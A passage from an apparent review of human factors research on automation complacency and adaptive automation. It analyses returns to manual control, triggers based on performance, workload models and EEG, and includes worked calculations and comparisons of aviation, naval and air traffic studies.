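- under static automation, the operator detects 30% of the faults that the computer misses;
- just after a ten-minute return, detection of the computer's misses is 65%, and the advantage over 30% then halves every 20 minutes.

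Let *f* be the 30% floor, *p* the 65% starting level, *h* the time in which the advantage halves and *T* the length of each automated period. The average detection rate over the automated period is then

*f* + (*p* − *f*) × (1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)) ÷ (0.693 × *T*/*h*).

This gives an average of just under 60% in the first ten minutes, which matches the figure for block 6 of the single-return experiment. The average over 40 minutes is 49%, well below the reported 62%, so the table includes a second version in which the advantage takes an hour to halve. The last column assumes no carry-over, so detection drops back to 30% as soon as the computer takes over again.

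| Automation between returns | Share of time under manual control | Average detection, advantage halves in 20 min | Average detection, advantage halves in 60 min | Average detection, no carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 33% | 55% | 61% | 30% |
| 40 minutes | 20% | 49% | 58% | 30% |
| 60 minutes | 14% | 45% | 55% | 30% |

With carry-over, the original researchers' suggestion works up to a point. If the advantage halved every 20 minutes, a designer who needed average detection of 50% could allow about 36 minutes of automation between returns. For 60%, the automated periods could last only about nine minutes, and the operator would spend more than half the time doing the job by hand. No schedule could raise the average above 65%, because detection starts at that level after each return. The required level can therefore determine the schedule only if it is below that ceiling,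 and the designer has to measure both the ceiling and the rate of decline for each task.

Without carry-over, the schedule makes no difference to monitoring under automation. The average over the whole cycle would still rise, but only because it includes the manual periods, when the operator does the work that the computer was supposed to take over. It would reach 45% with returns after every 20 minutes of automation and 36% with returns after every 60 minutes.

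With a good computer, repeated returns do more harm than good, as a single return did. Suppose the computer catches 14 of 16 faults and does nothing while the operator is in control. Without carry-over, the share of all faults caught falls from about 91% under static automation to 89% with 60 minutes of automation between returns, 88% with 40 minutes and 86% with 20.

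## Why a spell of manual work might improve later monitoring

A designer who knew why manual work sometimes improves monitoring could predict where else it would help and whether something simpler could replace it. In Morrison's collection, the original researchers briefly suggested that people lose some monitoring skill during long stretches of automation, and that they become less involved in an automated task as time passes. The second explanation would account for why the benefit of a return to manual control fades. The two problems need different remedies. Someone who has lost interest in a gauge may still read it well, and would benefit more from a reason to look at it than from practice in reading it.

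### What ten minutes of manual work might change

Lost skill is probably not the main problem in these experiments, because it is hard to forget in 40 minutes how to press a key when a pointer moves. Morrison and two colleagues call this a stable task, because the right response to a fault is nearly always the same. In dynamic tasks such as fuel management, by contrast, the same change can mean different things at different times, and the operator has to work out which. If manual work mainly refreshes people's understanding of a task, returning the fuel task to manual control should help more than returning the gauge task. People should also interpret what they see better afterward, without necessarily looking more often. Refreshed understanding would matter more for the plant operators who concerned Bainbridge, since they remain responsible for abnormal conditions after the routine work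 is automated.

Manual work might instead change what people believe about the computer. During the return they would discover how often the gauges go wrong, realise that the computer must have been missing faults, and trust it less. But the return gives them little new information if they were watching the warning lights beforehand. With the poorer computer of the 1993 experiment, nine faults in every block triggered a red light, and an operator with a 35% detection rate would catch about 2.5 of the other seven. That operator would already know of about 11.5 faults per block, and would find about 12 by hand. The return would surprise only someone who had overlooked many of the red lights. Many people may have done so, since the students whose eyes Avril and colleagues tracked spent less than a fifth of their time looking at the gauges.

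If manual work improves later monitoring by lowering trust in the computer, a manual period in which nothing goes wrong should be useless or even harmful, because it would suggest that the gauges rarely need attention. Telling people the computer's true record should help about as much as a manual period, provided they believe it.

A return to manual control could also rebuild the habit of checking the gauges. For ten minutes the operator keeps glancing at them and presses a key whenever a pointer moves, and some of this checking might continue after the computer takes over. The Navy programme's early experiments give this idea some support. They suggested that people put their effort into whichever tasks are easier or more rewarding. Under automation, looking at a gauge seldom gives the operator anything to do. If habit is the cause, longer manual periods with more faults should lead to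 more checking afterwards, and a warning alone should have little effect.

A spell of manual work might help simply because it gives people a change, whether or not it involves the gauges. If so, a rest or an unfamiliar puzzle should also help, and performance on the other tasks should improve along with monitoring. But people monitored well when they had nothing else to do, which is hard to explain if monotony causes poor monitoring.

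Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose a related cause that does not depend on boredom. In their malleable attentional resources theory, a person's capacity for attention shrinks when mental workload falls. If the theory is right, taking the gauges back would raise workload and restore the lost capacity, but so should any extra work, including ten minutes of harder tracking. One experiment in the Navy programme found something similar. When the researchers made the target in a tracking task wander faster, people did better on a classification task they were doing at the same time, and their tracking did not change significantly. But Morrison and colleagues thought people had switched to another way of tracking that left more attention for the second task.

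Finally, returning the gauges to manual control shows operators that the experimenter thinks the gauges matter. If that is why monitoring improves, a message saying that the gauges matter should have much the same effect. The nearest evidence is mildly discouraging. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, participants learned to run a simulated industrial process under instructions meant to vary their attentiveness by changing how engaged and accountable they felt. After several routine faults, the aid that helped them diagnose and manage faults failed just as a new fault occurred. Their performance fell significantly, and the instructions made comparatively little difference. But this experiment measured how people coped with a fault after their aid failed, and an operator can notice a fault promptly yet be slow to diagnose it. Instructions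 given at the start may also be easier to forget than a task that arrives halfway through.

### A network that learns not to respond

Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky built a computer model of the experimental findings in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000). A connectionist model is a network of simple units joined by links that grow stronger or weaker with experience. Some units can stand for what is on the screen, such as a displaced pointer, and others for actions, such as pressing a key.

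A network of this kind could become complacent. While a person does the task by hand, a displaced pointer always calls for a key press, so the link between the two grows strong. Once the computer takes over, it corrects most displaced pointers itself. Doing nothing is then usually the right response, so the link weakens. When the computer later misses a fault, the link is too weak for the displaced pointer to trigger a key press. A return to manual control makes the key press necessary again and strengthens the link.

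Farrell and Lewandowsky's model reproduces the drop in monitoring under automation, the improvement after an intermittent return to manual control, and the effects of computer reliability and task complexity. The complexity effect is presumably the finding that monitoring suffers when other work competes for attention. Reproducing all four effects with one mechanism is a real achievement, but the model was built to match results that experiments had already established, so they support it less than a successful new prediction would. The model also predates Jones's 2007 study, which found no carry-over benefit, so anyone using it now has to explain why monitoring sometimes doesn't recover.

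A toy version with a single link, much simpler than the published network, shows what the habit explanation has to account for. Let *s* be the strength of the link, and treat it as the chance of detecting a fault. Each fault moves *s* a fraction *a* of the way towards a target *t*:

*s* → *s* + *a*(*t* − *s*).

Suppose *t* is 75% under manual control and 30% under automation, and 16 faults occur every ten minutes. For one manual block to raise detection from 30% to 65%, *a* must be about 0.09. If people lose the habit under automation as fast as they regain it under manual control, detection falls back to 38% within ten minutes of automation resuming. If they lose it more slowly, the benefit lasts longer, but the original decline in detection is also slower. The table compares both versions with the reported averages, assuming people begin the experiment at 75%.

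| | First 40 minutes of automation | 40 minutes after the return |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in the single-return experiment | 35% | 62% |
| Toy model, unlearning as fast as relearning (*a* = 0.09) | 38% | 36% |
| Toy model, unlearning about 13 times slower (*a* = 0.007) | 66% | 63% |

Neither version fits both periods. People seem to have lost the habit quickly the first time and slowly the second time, so the return to manual control must have done more than put them back where they started. They may have learned something new about the computer. Alternatively, the original instruction to concentrate on the other tasks may have kept detection low from the start, and the return to manual control partly cancelled that effect.

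The version with equal speeds does fit Jones's result. A five-minute return to manual control with eight faults would raise detection to 54%, but the average gain over the next 20 minutes would be only about 8 percentage points. An experiment the size of Jones's could easily miss a gain that small.

The toy model also cannot explain why alternating reliability improved monitoring in the 1993 experiment. If a single link tracked how often a response is needed, the alternating group's monitoring would fall between that of the groups with constantly good and constantly poor computers. Farrell and Lewandowsky's network reproduces the effect of variability, so it must do more than track how often a response is needed.

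In *A Qualitative Systems Dynamic Model of Human Monitoring of Automated systems*, White settled for a qualitative model rather than a numerical one because there were too few data to describe the causal pathways completely. A qualitative account seems safer for the carry-over benefit, because several mechanisms could produce a rise followed by a decline, and group averages from a handful of people are not enough to distinguish them.

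### Letting people experience failures in training

If people monitor badly because they expect too much of the computer, a trainer could correct that expectation before the work starts and leave the computer in charge. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested a version of this with 24 participants, who ran a simulated industrial process while doing several tasks at once. An automated aid raised an alarm when something went wrong and suggested a diagnosis. During training, some participants experienced faults that the aid missed, while the others were only told that failures might occur.

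The participants who had experienced misses were less complacent about the alarms. They also made fewer omission errors (failing to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it). But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others, and they were just as likely to make commission errors (following wrong advice).

This is evidence that people can become better monitors without any change in who does the task. It also suggests that a warning alone is not enough, since the comparison group had one. The benefit was limited to alarms, which fits a lesson about missed alarms better than a general rise in alertness, because more alert people should have checked the diagnoses too. With about 12 people in each group, though, Bahner and colleagues could have failed to detect a moderate effect on how people checked the diagnoses. Experiencing a missed alarm may also have given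 people practice in finding a fault unaided, so changed expectations may not explain the whole benefit.

Operators in the flight simulation experienced failures in every block but kept missing them, probably because people learn from a failure only if they notice it. The poorer computer, for example, catches nine of 16 faults, or 56%. An operator who sees all the red lights but notices only 35% of the faults it misses would conclude that it catches 79%. One who notices 75% of them would estimate 63%, which is closer to the true figure. Complacency can therefore sustain itself, because people who check less see fewer failures and so have less reason to check. Failures in training can break this cycle if the trainer makes sure that people discover them.

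Training has a practical advantage over a return to manual control, because nobody has to take a task away from a computer that does it well. But training comes before the work begins, and its effect could fade over months without an automation failure, while a return to manual control can come whenever monitoring has started to decline. Trainers could repeat the session, but how often they would need to depends on how long the effect lasts, and testing people after a single session provides little evidence of that.

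### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Testing four alternatives to an ordinary return would largely distinguish these explanations. The table gives the result each explanation predicts for later monitoring of the gauges.

| If manual work helps by… | Manual period without faults | Rest break | Feedback on missed failures | Warning about reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refreshing understanding of the task | Small benefit | None | Some benefit | None |
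| lowering trust in the computer | None, or harm | None | Large benefit | Benefit, if believed |
| rebuilding a habit | Some benefit, from looking | None | Small benefit | Little or none |
| relieving monotony | Benefit | Benefit | Little or none | Little or none |
| raising workload and so attention | Benefit, if demanding enough | None, or harm | Little or none | None |
| showing that the gauges matter | Benefit | None | Benefit | Some benefit |

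The manual period without faults is the most informative condition, because operators are still responsible for the task and still look at the instruments, but they see no evidence that anything goes wrong. The original experiments did not include this condition. The Hong Kong flight-simulator study came close. Its students watched their instruments more after takeovers in which apparently nothing went wrong, which is some evidence against the idea that people must encounter faults before they will watch more closely. But the students may have watched more because they expected another takeover, and the study had no condition with faults for comparison.

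The original experiments had no rest group either, and no group that received feedback on missed failures while the computer kept monitoring the gauges. A laboratory could easily add such feedback by showing operators, after each block, how many failures the computer had missed and how many of those they had caught. Bahner and colleagues included a warning, but they compared it with experience of failures in training, not with a return to manual control.

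An experiment could compare all four alternatives with an ordinary return to manual control and with static automation, but it would have to be much larger than the original. If individual detection rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a study needs about 38 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point difference, which is roughly half the benefit first reported. Six groups would need about 230 people in total. Eye tracking could distinguish people who look more often from people who get more out of each look. The experimenters should also tell half of each group, truthfully, that no more changes of control are coming. If only the people who weren't told keep watching the gauges, they are probably preparing for the next takeover.

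## Triggers based on task events, performance and estimated workload

A timetable can start a return to manual control without any information about the operator. A scheme that responds to the operator has to keep checking whether its last change of control still makes sense, and it does so in a loop. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, divide the loop into monitoring, estimation and adaptation. In slightly more detail, the system:

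1. measures something, such as the operator's errors or the number of tasks in progress;
2. turns the measurement into an estimate of the operator's state, often mental workload;
3. compares the estimate with a threshold;
4. moves a task to the computer or to the operator if the estimate has crossed the threshold;
5. measures again, and keeps or reverses the change.

De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* (2009), compare adaptive automation to an aircraft's engine controller, which gradually supplies less fuel for the same speed as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. In a human-machine system, the operator's capacity drifts and the controller adjusts the division of work. The comparison is helpful but makes the problem look easier than it is. An aircraft's weight falls predictably and engineers know how to measure it, while workload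 can jump within seconds and researchers do not agree on how to define it.

The loop also doesn't determine whether a low score should give the operator a task or take one away. In the single-return experiment, operators got the gauges back if their detection rate was below 57%, but in most of the experiments described below, they lost a task when their score was low. A score alone can't show whether the operator needs relief or re-engagement, so the designer has to decide on other grounds.

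| Trigger | What goes in | Which way control moves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task event | An occurrence specified in advance, or a count such as the number of aircraft | Usually to the computer when the event occurs | Takes no account of how the operator is coping; does nothing about events that nobody anticipated |
| Performance | Errors, missed signals or response times | To the computer if manual work suffers; to the operator if monitoring suffers | Acts after the decline has begun; needs many responses for a reliable estimate |
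| Workload model | The number, type and combination of current tasks | To the computer above an upper limit; to the operator below a lower one | Gives the same estimate for a fresh expert and a tired novice |

### Events and traffic counts

An event trigger is the simplest of the three, because the designer only has to list the events and the response to each. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) gives the example of a combat aircraft that activates all its defences when a particular attack manoeuvre begins. The response is immediate and can follow existing tactics. But the aircraft would activate its defences whether or not the pilot needed help, and it would not respond to an emergency the designer hadn't foreseen.

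Automation can also be triggered by the number of things that need attention. Hilburn, Jorna and colleagues (1997), in *The effect of adaptive air traffic control (ATC) decision aiding on controller mental workload*, used the number of aircraft in a controller's sector to decide when to provide an automated aid. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that adaptive aiding can improve on both manual control and static automation. Because controllers got more help as traffic increased, the study tested relief from overload. It examined the controllers' workload, not whether they detected failures of the aid.

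The number of aircraft is a reasonable first estimate of a controller's workload, but it can be wrong. Twelve aircraft following one another along a single route may need less thought than six on crossing routes, and a controller who has just come on shift may easily handle a number that would overwhelm a tired colleague.

### Performance and the problem of few responses

Measuring performance accounts for some of these differences between people, but it takes time. A system needs roughly 15 failures to distinguish a good monitor, who detects 75% of the computer's failures, from a poor one, who detects 35%, if the designer accepts being wrong about one time in twenty. With the poorer computer of the 1993 experiment, which missed seven faults every ten minutes, collecting them would take about 21 minutes. With the better computer, it would take 75 minutes. With equipment that fails once a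 month, it would take more than a year, even if the system had a record of every failure.

Many experimenters avoid the problem by giving people a secondary task that requires frequent responses and treating poor performance on it as a sign of high workload. De Greef and Arciszewski consider this unworkable outside the laboratory because nobody wants to add an artificial task to a real operator's job.

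A system can also judge the quality of an operator's decisions before their consequences appear. *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of trigger in a simplified air traffic control task. The system aimed to prevent high workload, so it is a form of operator relief. A poor routing decision may create extra work several minutes later, and a system that detects it can offer help before then. However, the system needs its own standard for a good decision, and a controller may have sensible reasons for departing from it.

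### NASA's experiments with transfers in both directions

*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) reports two experiments, run for NASA, on performance triggers that could both take a task away and give it back. The students' main task was to keep the water in two reservoirs within limits. They also clicked on a bar when it turned red and reset any of four gauges that rose too high. Only the gauge task could be automated.

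In the first experiment, with 17 students, the computer took over the gauges when a reservoir went outside its limits. In a broader version of the rule, it also took over if the student made errors on more than 10% of gauge events or responded slowly to the red bar four times in a row. A response was slow if it took more than one standard deviation longer than the student's own average.

The requirement for four slow responses illustrates a general trade-off between false alarms and delay. If response times were independent and normally distributed, about 16% would exceed the limit even when nothing was wrong, but four in a row would do so only about once in 1,600 sets of four. The stricter rule therefore prevents nearly all false alarms, but it delays the trigger by three more responses. That takes seconds in Montgomery's task but could take an hour in a control room where the operator acts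 every twenty minutes.

Montgomery compared letting students end the automation and take the gauges back at will with having the computer return them once performance had recovered. Automatic returns reduced the time under automation from an average of 53 display updates to 30. They also reduced the share of gauge events that received a correct response, from about 93% to 87%. With automatic returns, students pressed gauge keys by mistake during 9% of automated updates, compared with 6% when they chose when to take the gauges back. Neither arrangement was better for the reservoirs. Relieving students of the gauges was meant to help with the main task, but it evidently did little for it.

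In the second experiment, with 18 students, the computer sounded a tone when it was time to switch in either direction, and the student made the switch. With this arrangement, mistaken key presses were no longer more common than when the computer only took the gauges away. Montgomery also compared a fixed threshold with a rule that required performance to keep getting worse for two display updates after crossing it. The second rule led to less automation (45 updates against 57) and a higher score (1,577 points against 1,377). But the scoring rewarded students only for gauges they reset themselves. When Montgomery also credited those the computer reset, the difference in score was no longer significant.

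Montgomery concluded that there was essentially no evidence for an advantage in correcting underload as well as overload. This result provides little evidence about returns as a remedy for complacency, because each run lasted less than ten minutes, probably too short for monitoring to deteriorate, and the computer monitored the gauges without any failures for students to detect. The returns also came when students were doing well and presumably had attention to spare, whereas the performance-based return in the single-return experiment came when people were doing badly.

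Montgomery's method has another limitation that would matter in practice. While the computer handled the gauges, students did not respond to them, so only their performance on the other two tasks could show whether they had recovered. A system that automates more tasks therefore has less evidence for deciding when to return them to manual control.

### One operator and several uncrewed vehicles

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser's experiment is often cited as the more encouraging evidence for performance triggers. Sixteen young adults supervised an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle on simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets from the aircraft, dealt with obstacles in the ground vehicle's path, answered radio messages and watched a map. An icon on the map moved eight times per mission, and they had to press a key if they noticed. Parasuraman and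 colleagues measured situation awareness with these key presses and with yes-or-no questions about the mission.

In a preliminary experiment, another 16 people noticed 35% of the icon moves that occurred while they were working on the aircraft task, but only 13% when the ground vehicle's status bar flashed at the same time.

Each person in the main experiment flew four missions under each of three arrangements. In the manual missions, they had no help. In the static missions, an automated system began identifying targets halfway through. In the adaptive missions, it began at the same halfway point, but only if the person had failed to reach a criterion of 50% on the first four icon moves. Once on, it stayed on until the mission ended. ("Static" here therefore refers to help that arrived on a fixed schedule, not to help throughout.)

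The first two rows of the results table cover the second half of the missions. The workload ratings ran from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

People with automated target identification noticed about twice as many icon moves as people without it, answered more questions correctly and reported less workload. People without it scored below the 50% that guessing would give on the questions, so they were probably leaving many unanswered. People also noticed significantly more icon moves and reported significantly less workload in the adaptive missions than in the static ones, but they did not do significantly better on the questions.

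It is hard to see how the trigger could have produced that last advantage. Under high task load, every participant fell short of the criterion, so everyone got help at the same moment in the adaptive missions as in the static ones. Under low load, three people got no help in the first set of missions and one got none in the second, so help came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions. The results were the same when Parasuraman and colleagues left out the people who had not received help, so sparing good performers unnecessary help can't explain the difference. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the difference in workload ratings was highly significant. Perhaps people knew which arrangement they were working under and this affected how they worked or rated it, but there is no obvious explanation in the published procedure.

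Parasuraman and colleagues also reported that the trigger evened out performance. The three people who received no help had noticed more icon moves in the first half than the other 13, but the two groups did equally well in the second. Some of this would happen without the trigger, because four icon moves are a very small test, and people who do unusually well on one such test tend to do less well on the next. If noticing two of the four was enough to pass, someone who notices half of all moves in the long run would fail 31% of the time, and someone who notices 30% would pass 35% of the time.

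The experiment tested relief from overload. It did not measure whether people detected errors made by the automated target identification, and it never returned a task to manual control. The icon moves were changes in the battlefield, and a person with more time to look at the map would notice more of them.

De Visser and Parasuraman followed this with experiments on human-robot teams in 2011. According to Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025), participants reported lower workload with adaptive help than with static help or none, and by the end they trusted the robots more than participants with static help did. This somewhat strengthens the case that adaptive help relieves workload, but it doesn't change the conclusions about monitoring. Greater trust could make monitoring worse if it leads people to check less. Johnson also lists this work among studies in which a few participants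 were bored when the system did a lot for them.

### Estimating workload from the task

A system that uses a workload model can adjust tasks before the operator makes mistakes. The model assigns a score to each combination of tasks, and the system adds or removes tasks to keep the score within limits. The US Army's aeromedical laboratory used this method in the 2026 study by Vogl and colleagues. The laboratory's 2024 version of the task battery already had automation that could respond to performance. For the 2026 study, the researchers linked the battery to an established workload model, which estimates how much simultaneous tasks interfere with one another.

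They scored 192 combinations of task states in advance. During a session, the software looked up the current combination, displayed the estimated workload for the previous ten seconds and projected it five seconds ahead. If the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system selected a task to automate. If it fell below a lower limit, the system selected one to return to the operator. In each case it chose the task with the largest predicted benefit. Depending on the session, it either made the change itself or suggested it to the operator.

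This study tests both relief and return to manual control, which is unusual. But all 24 Army aviators used the adaptive system in all four sessions, with no static or fully manual session. The study can therefore compare versions of the system, but it can't show whether the trigger helped. The automation performed its tasks at about 80 to 85% of a perfect score, so there were errors to notice. The researchers measured workload, situation awareness and trust, but did not report how often the aviators detected these errors.

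The five-second projection also relied on the software reading upcoming task states from the file that controlled the simulation, and a real cockpit has no such file. On a real flight, a system could predict planned events such as a descent, but not the radio call or pump failure that overloads an already busy pilot. The researchers describe the arrangement as a way around physiological monitoring, which they consider too noisy at present to control automation reliably.

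A more basic problem is that a complacent operator's workload may never fall to the lower limit. The people who neglected the gauges in the 1993 experiment were busy, so a workload model would rate their workload fairly high and leave the gauges with the computer. It would return the gauges during a quiet period, when the operator is more likely to be checking them already.

### Combining triggers on a naval ship

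Since each kind of trigger has its own weakness, de Greef and Arciszewski proposed combining them. Their setting was the command centre of a warship, where an officer monitors "tracks", the system's records of nearby ships and aircraft. For each track, someone has to identify the ship or aircraft and work out whether it is friendly and whether it poses a threat.

The officer and the computer each assess every track, and the system stores their assessments separately. The computer's involvement can range from giving advice on request, to pointing out disagreements, to acting on its own assessment with or without telling the officer. Changing how many tracks fall under each arrangement adjusts the officer's workload much more finely than automating a whole task.

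The system would use two sets of triggers. The first consists of critical events and works as a safety net. If a track comes within a set distance of the ship and nobody has identified it, the computer steps in for that track, however busy or idle the officer is. The second set deals with general overload and combines two estimates:

- Performance: the number of disagreements between the officer's assessments and the computer's, and the officer's average time to respond when the system points one out.
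- Expected workload: the total number of tracks, the amount of switching between tracks and tasks, and the number of tracks that are hostile, suspect or unknown.

The two estimates complement each other because the tracks indicate early how much work is coming, while the officer's responses show whether it is causing trouble. If performance falls as difficult tracks accumulate, overload is a plausible cause, and the computer can take over some of the easier tracks. If performance falls when there is little to do, the officer may be distracted or bored, and taking work away could make things worse.

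De Greef and Arciszewski wanted to combine two performance measures because neither worked well alone. Significant disagreements were infrequent, and response times varied so widely that an average over a few minutes was unreliable. The sparse-data problem therefore arises even in a job with dozens of objects to assess.

Their first experiment tested the workload model. Eighteen students handled scenarios with 9, 19 or 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 or 16 behaved in a hostile way. Workload ratings rose significantly at each step. Because the number of tracks and their difficulty rose together, the experiment could not show how much each contributed.

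The second used four naval warfare officers and four assistants on a realistic workstation. Smuggling scenarios had a larger share of ambiguous tracks than conventional warfare scenarios. There, participants left more tracks waiting for a first look, responded more slowly and had more unresolved disagreements with the computer. Yet they did not report higher workload. One said his rating should have been the maximum for much of the time, because he had not finished the work. De Greef and Arciszewski suggest that participants kept their effort comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting more risk elsewhere.

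This is a good argument against relying on people's reports of workload alone. The statistical tests probably overstated the strength of the evidence, because they seem to have treated many time periods from the same eight people largely as separate observations. But the mismatch between the ratings and the unfinished work is plausible, and it should worry designers because an operator can bring workload back to normal by quietly doing less of the job.

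The sessions analysed here had no adaptive automation, so they tested the components of the combined trigger but not its effects. In other sessions of the second experiment, which used mainly performance triggers, participants performed better with adaptive than with non-adaptive support and again reported no difference in workload. Those sessions tested adaptive support as a way to relieve participants. Neither experiment measured the detection of automation failures.

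The disagreement measure could be misleading as a guard against complacency. An officer who accepts all of the computer's identifications without checking them will never disagree with it and will respond quickly to any prompt, and so will score very well on both disagreement and response time. A careful officer who finds the computer's mistakes will disagree more often and may respond more slowly, so the system could increase automation for the officer who is monitoring better.

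### Which trigger does best

Johnson's meta-analysis pools results from 35 studies. Johnson ranks triggers based on the operator's state first, event triggers second and performance triggers last. Performance triggers were also the least consistent. Johnson suggests that operators may find it stressful or annoying when a system takes over after they make a mistake, especially a small one they could have corrected themselves.

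The ranking fits the weaknesses described above, but it is not strong evidence for choosing one trigger over another. The studies differed in their tasks and forms of automation as well as their triggers, and Johnson gives no separate effect sizes for the three kinds of trigger. The pooled benefit for safety, about 0.3 standard deviations, combines failure detection with situation awareness and recovery from failures. It also combines comparisons against static automation with comparisons against manual control, so it can't be used to determine whether a trigger helps people detect automation failures.

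### Predicting how well someone would take over

Most performance triggers respond only after performance declines. In *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), Natalie Griffiths and colleagues proposed predicting how well a controller would cope if the automation failed in the next few minutes, and changing the automation beforehand if the predicted performance was poor. This addresses complacency more directly than any of the workload triggers, because it predicts what people do when the computer misses something.

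In the 2022 study, participants supervised simulated air traffic with an automated system that detected and resolved most conflicts (pairs of aircraft that would come too close together). Occasionally the system missed one and the participant had to step in. Participants periodically rated their workload, fatigue and trust in the automation. When their trust rose above their own average, they were slower to deal with the next missed conflict, unless their trust was low to begin with. People with low average fatigue responded faster when their fatigue rose, but workload made no difference to response times.

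*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) then tried to repeat these findings with 204 students. Half had the same automation as before. The other half had a system that only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the student to decide whether they were in conflict. Both systems failed on six of 30 conflicts. The simulation paused every three minutes for ratings from 1 to 10, and the researchers used the last two ratings before each failure to predict the response.

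The earlier trust and fatigue effects did not reappear. Across both groups, students were less likely to catch a missed conflict when their workload or fatigue was above their own average, and more likely when their trust was above average. A one-point rise in workload divided the odds of success by 1.75, so a student who would normally catch 70% of missed conflicts would catch about 57%. A one-point rise in trust multiplied the odds by 1.36, so the same student would catch about 76%.

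A trigger based on the 2022 results would treat rising trust as a warning, whereas one based on the 2025 results would treat it as a good sign. The studies don't flatly contradict each other, because the first found an effect on speed and the second on accuracy. But a designer still has to choose one interpretation. Even the workload effect is modest for this purpose. If the system intervened whenever workload was one point above normal, the person in the example would have caught the missed conflict without help more than half the time.

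A prediction of poor takeover also leaves open how to respond. Giving conflict detection back to an overloaded controller would keep them involved but add to the overload. More automation would reduce the load but leave them less involved in the task when the automation fails. Griffiths and colleagues also mention rescheduling work, which may be the safer choice for someone who is tired as well as busy, but they tested none of these responses. Both studies measured how people handled automation failures, and neither changed the automation in response to a rating. They are therefore evidence about a possible trigger, but not about relief or return to manual control.

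The ratings would be a nuisance in real work, as the researchers acknowledge, since few controllers can pause their work every three minutes to answer four questions. In the same experiment, students whose system only highlighted possible conflicts dealt with conflicts the system missed about 12 seconds faster than students whose system resolved conflicts for them. They also raised more false alarms and were not significantly more likely to catch the missed conflicts. Still, this faster response came from a fixed design with less automation, which did not have to estimate anyone's state.

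## Triggers based on brain activity and other bodily signals

An operator supervising a working machine may not press a key for many minutes, which leaves a performance trigger almost nothing to measure, but the operator's brain, heart and eyes produce signals continuously. Because these signals come from the individual operator, they might also distinguish a fresh expert from a tired novice, which a workload model can't do. *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) lists heart-rate variability, blinks, pupil size and the skin's electrical activity among the candidates. Most of the experiments below used electroencephalography (EEG), which records small voltages on the scalp produced by activity in the outer layer of the brain. Heart rate and pupil size are easier to record, but physical effort also speeds up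 the heart, and bright light narrows the pupil.

### The engagement index

EEG voltages rise and fall at many speeds at once, and researchers sort these fluctuations into frequency bands. In most of the experiments described here, theta runs from 4 to 8 cycles per second, alpha from 8 to 13 and beta from 13 to 22. Alert people tend to show more beta and less alpha and theta. At NASA, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, combined the three bands into an engagement index:

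engagement = beta power ÷ (alpha power + theta power).

Later reports multiply the result by 20, which gives values mostly between 2 and 20. In the version that Prinzel and colleagues used, one cycle of the control loop went like this:

1. Four electrodes on the top and back of the head picked up the voltages, and an amplifier filtered out very slow and very fast changes.
2. Software cut the recording into pieces of about 2.5 seconds. It ignored any piece in which the voltage exceeded a preset limit for more than a quarter of the time, because such large voltages usually come from movement.
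3. The software calculated the power in each band and, from that, the index.
4. Every two seconds, it averaged the index over the previous 20 seconds.
5. It compared this average with the person's own baseline, recorded beforehand while the person sat quietly.
6. If the average had crossed the baseline, the software switched the tracking task between the person and the computer.

Under the negative feedback rule, the system returns the task to the person when engagement is low and automates it when engagement is high, so each switch should push engagement back towards the baseline. The positive feedback rule does the opposite, which should push engagement further from the baseline. The table applies both rules to invented band powers, given as percentages of total EEG power.

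| Moment | Beta | Alpha | Theta | 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta) | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24% | 28% | 32% | 8 | – | – |
| Attention drifting | 21% | 32% | 38% | 6 | Person tracks | Computer tracks |
| Absorbed in the work | 27% | 26% | 28% | 10 | Computer tracks | Person tracks |

Averaging over 20 seconds keeps the task from switching at every brief change in the signal, but delays the response. If this person's index fell suddenly from 10 to 6, the average would take just over ten seconds to drop below 8. That is still much faster than scoring an operator on rare automation failures.

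### Testing the index by reversing the rule

Positive feedback would be a poor rule for a working system, since it takes work away from people as they lose interest, but researchers used it to check whether the index measures anything relevant. If the index reflects engagement and tracking by hand raises engagement, control should switch often under negative feedback, because the person gets the task when the index is low, the index rises, the computer takes the task back and the index falls again. Under positive feedback, control should switch less often, because a person with a high index keeps tracking, which keeps the index high. If the index had nothing to do with the task, reversing the rule would not change the number of switches.

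Pope and colleagues tried several formulas in this way and found that beta divided by the sum of alpha and theta gave the clearest contrast. In *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, Freeman (1995) reported that their study had only six participants and repeated the test with 36. Groups of twelve each used one of three indices for three 16-minute trials, with feedback alternating between negative and positive every four minutes. Only Pope and colleagues' preferred index consistently produced more switches under negative feedback.

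This is good evidence that the index responds to whether a person is tracking by hand, but weaker evidence that it measures attention, because a forearm sensor that detected joystick movements would pass the same test. Muscle activity can also add power to an EEG recording, particularly at the faster frequencies that overlap with beta.

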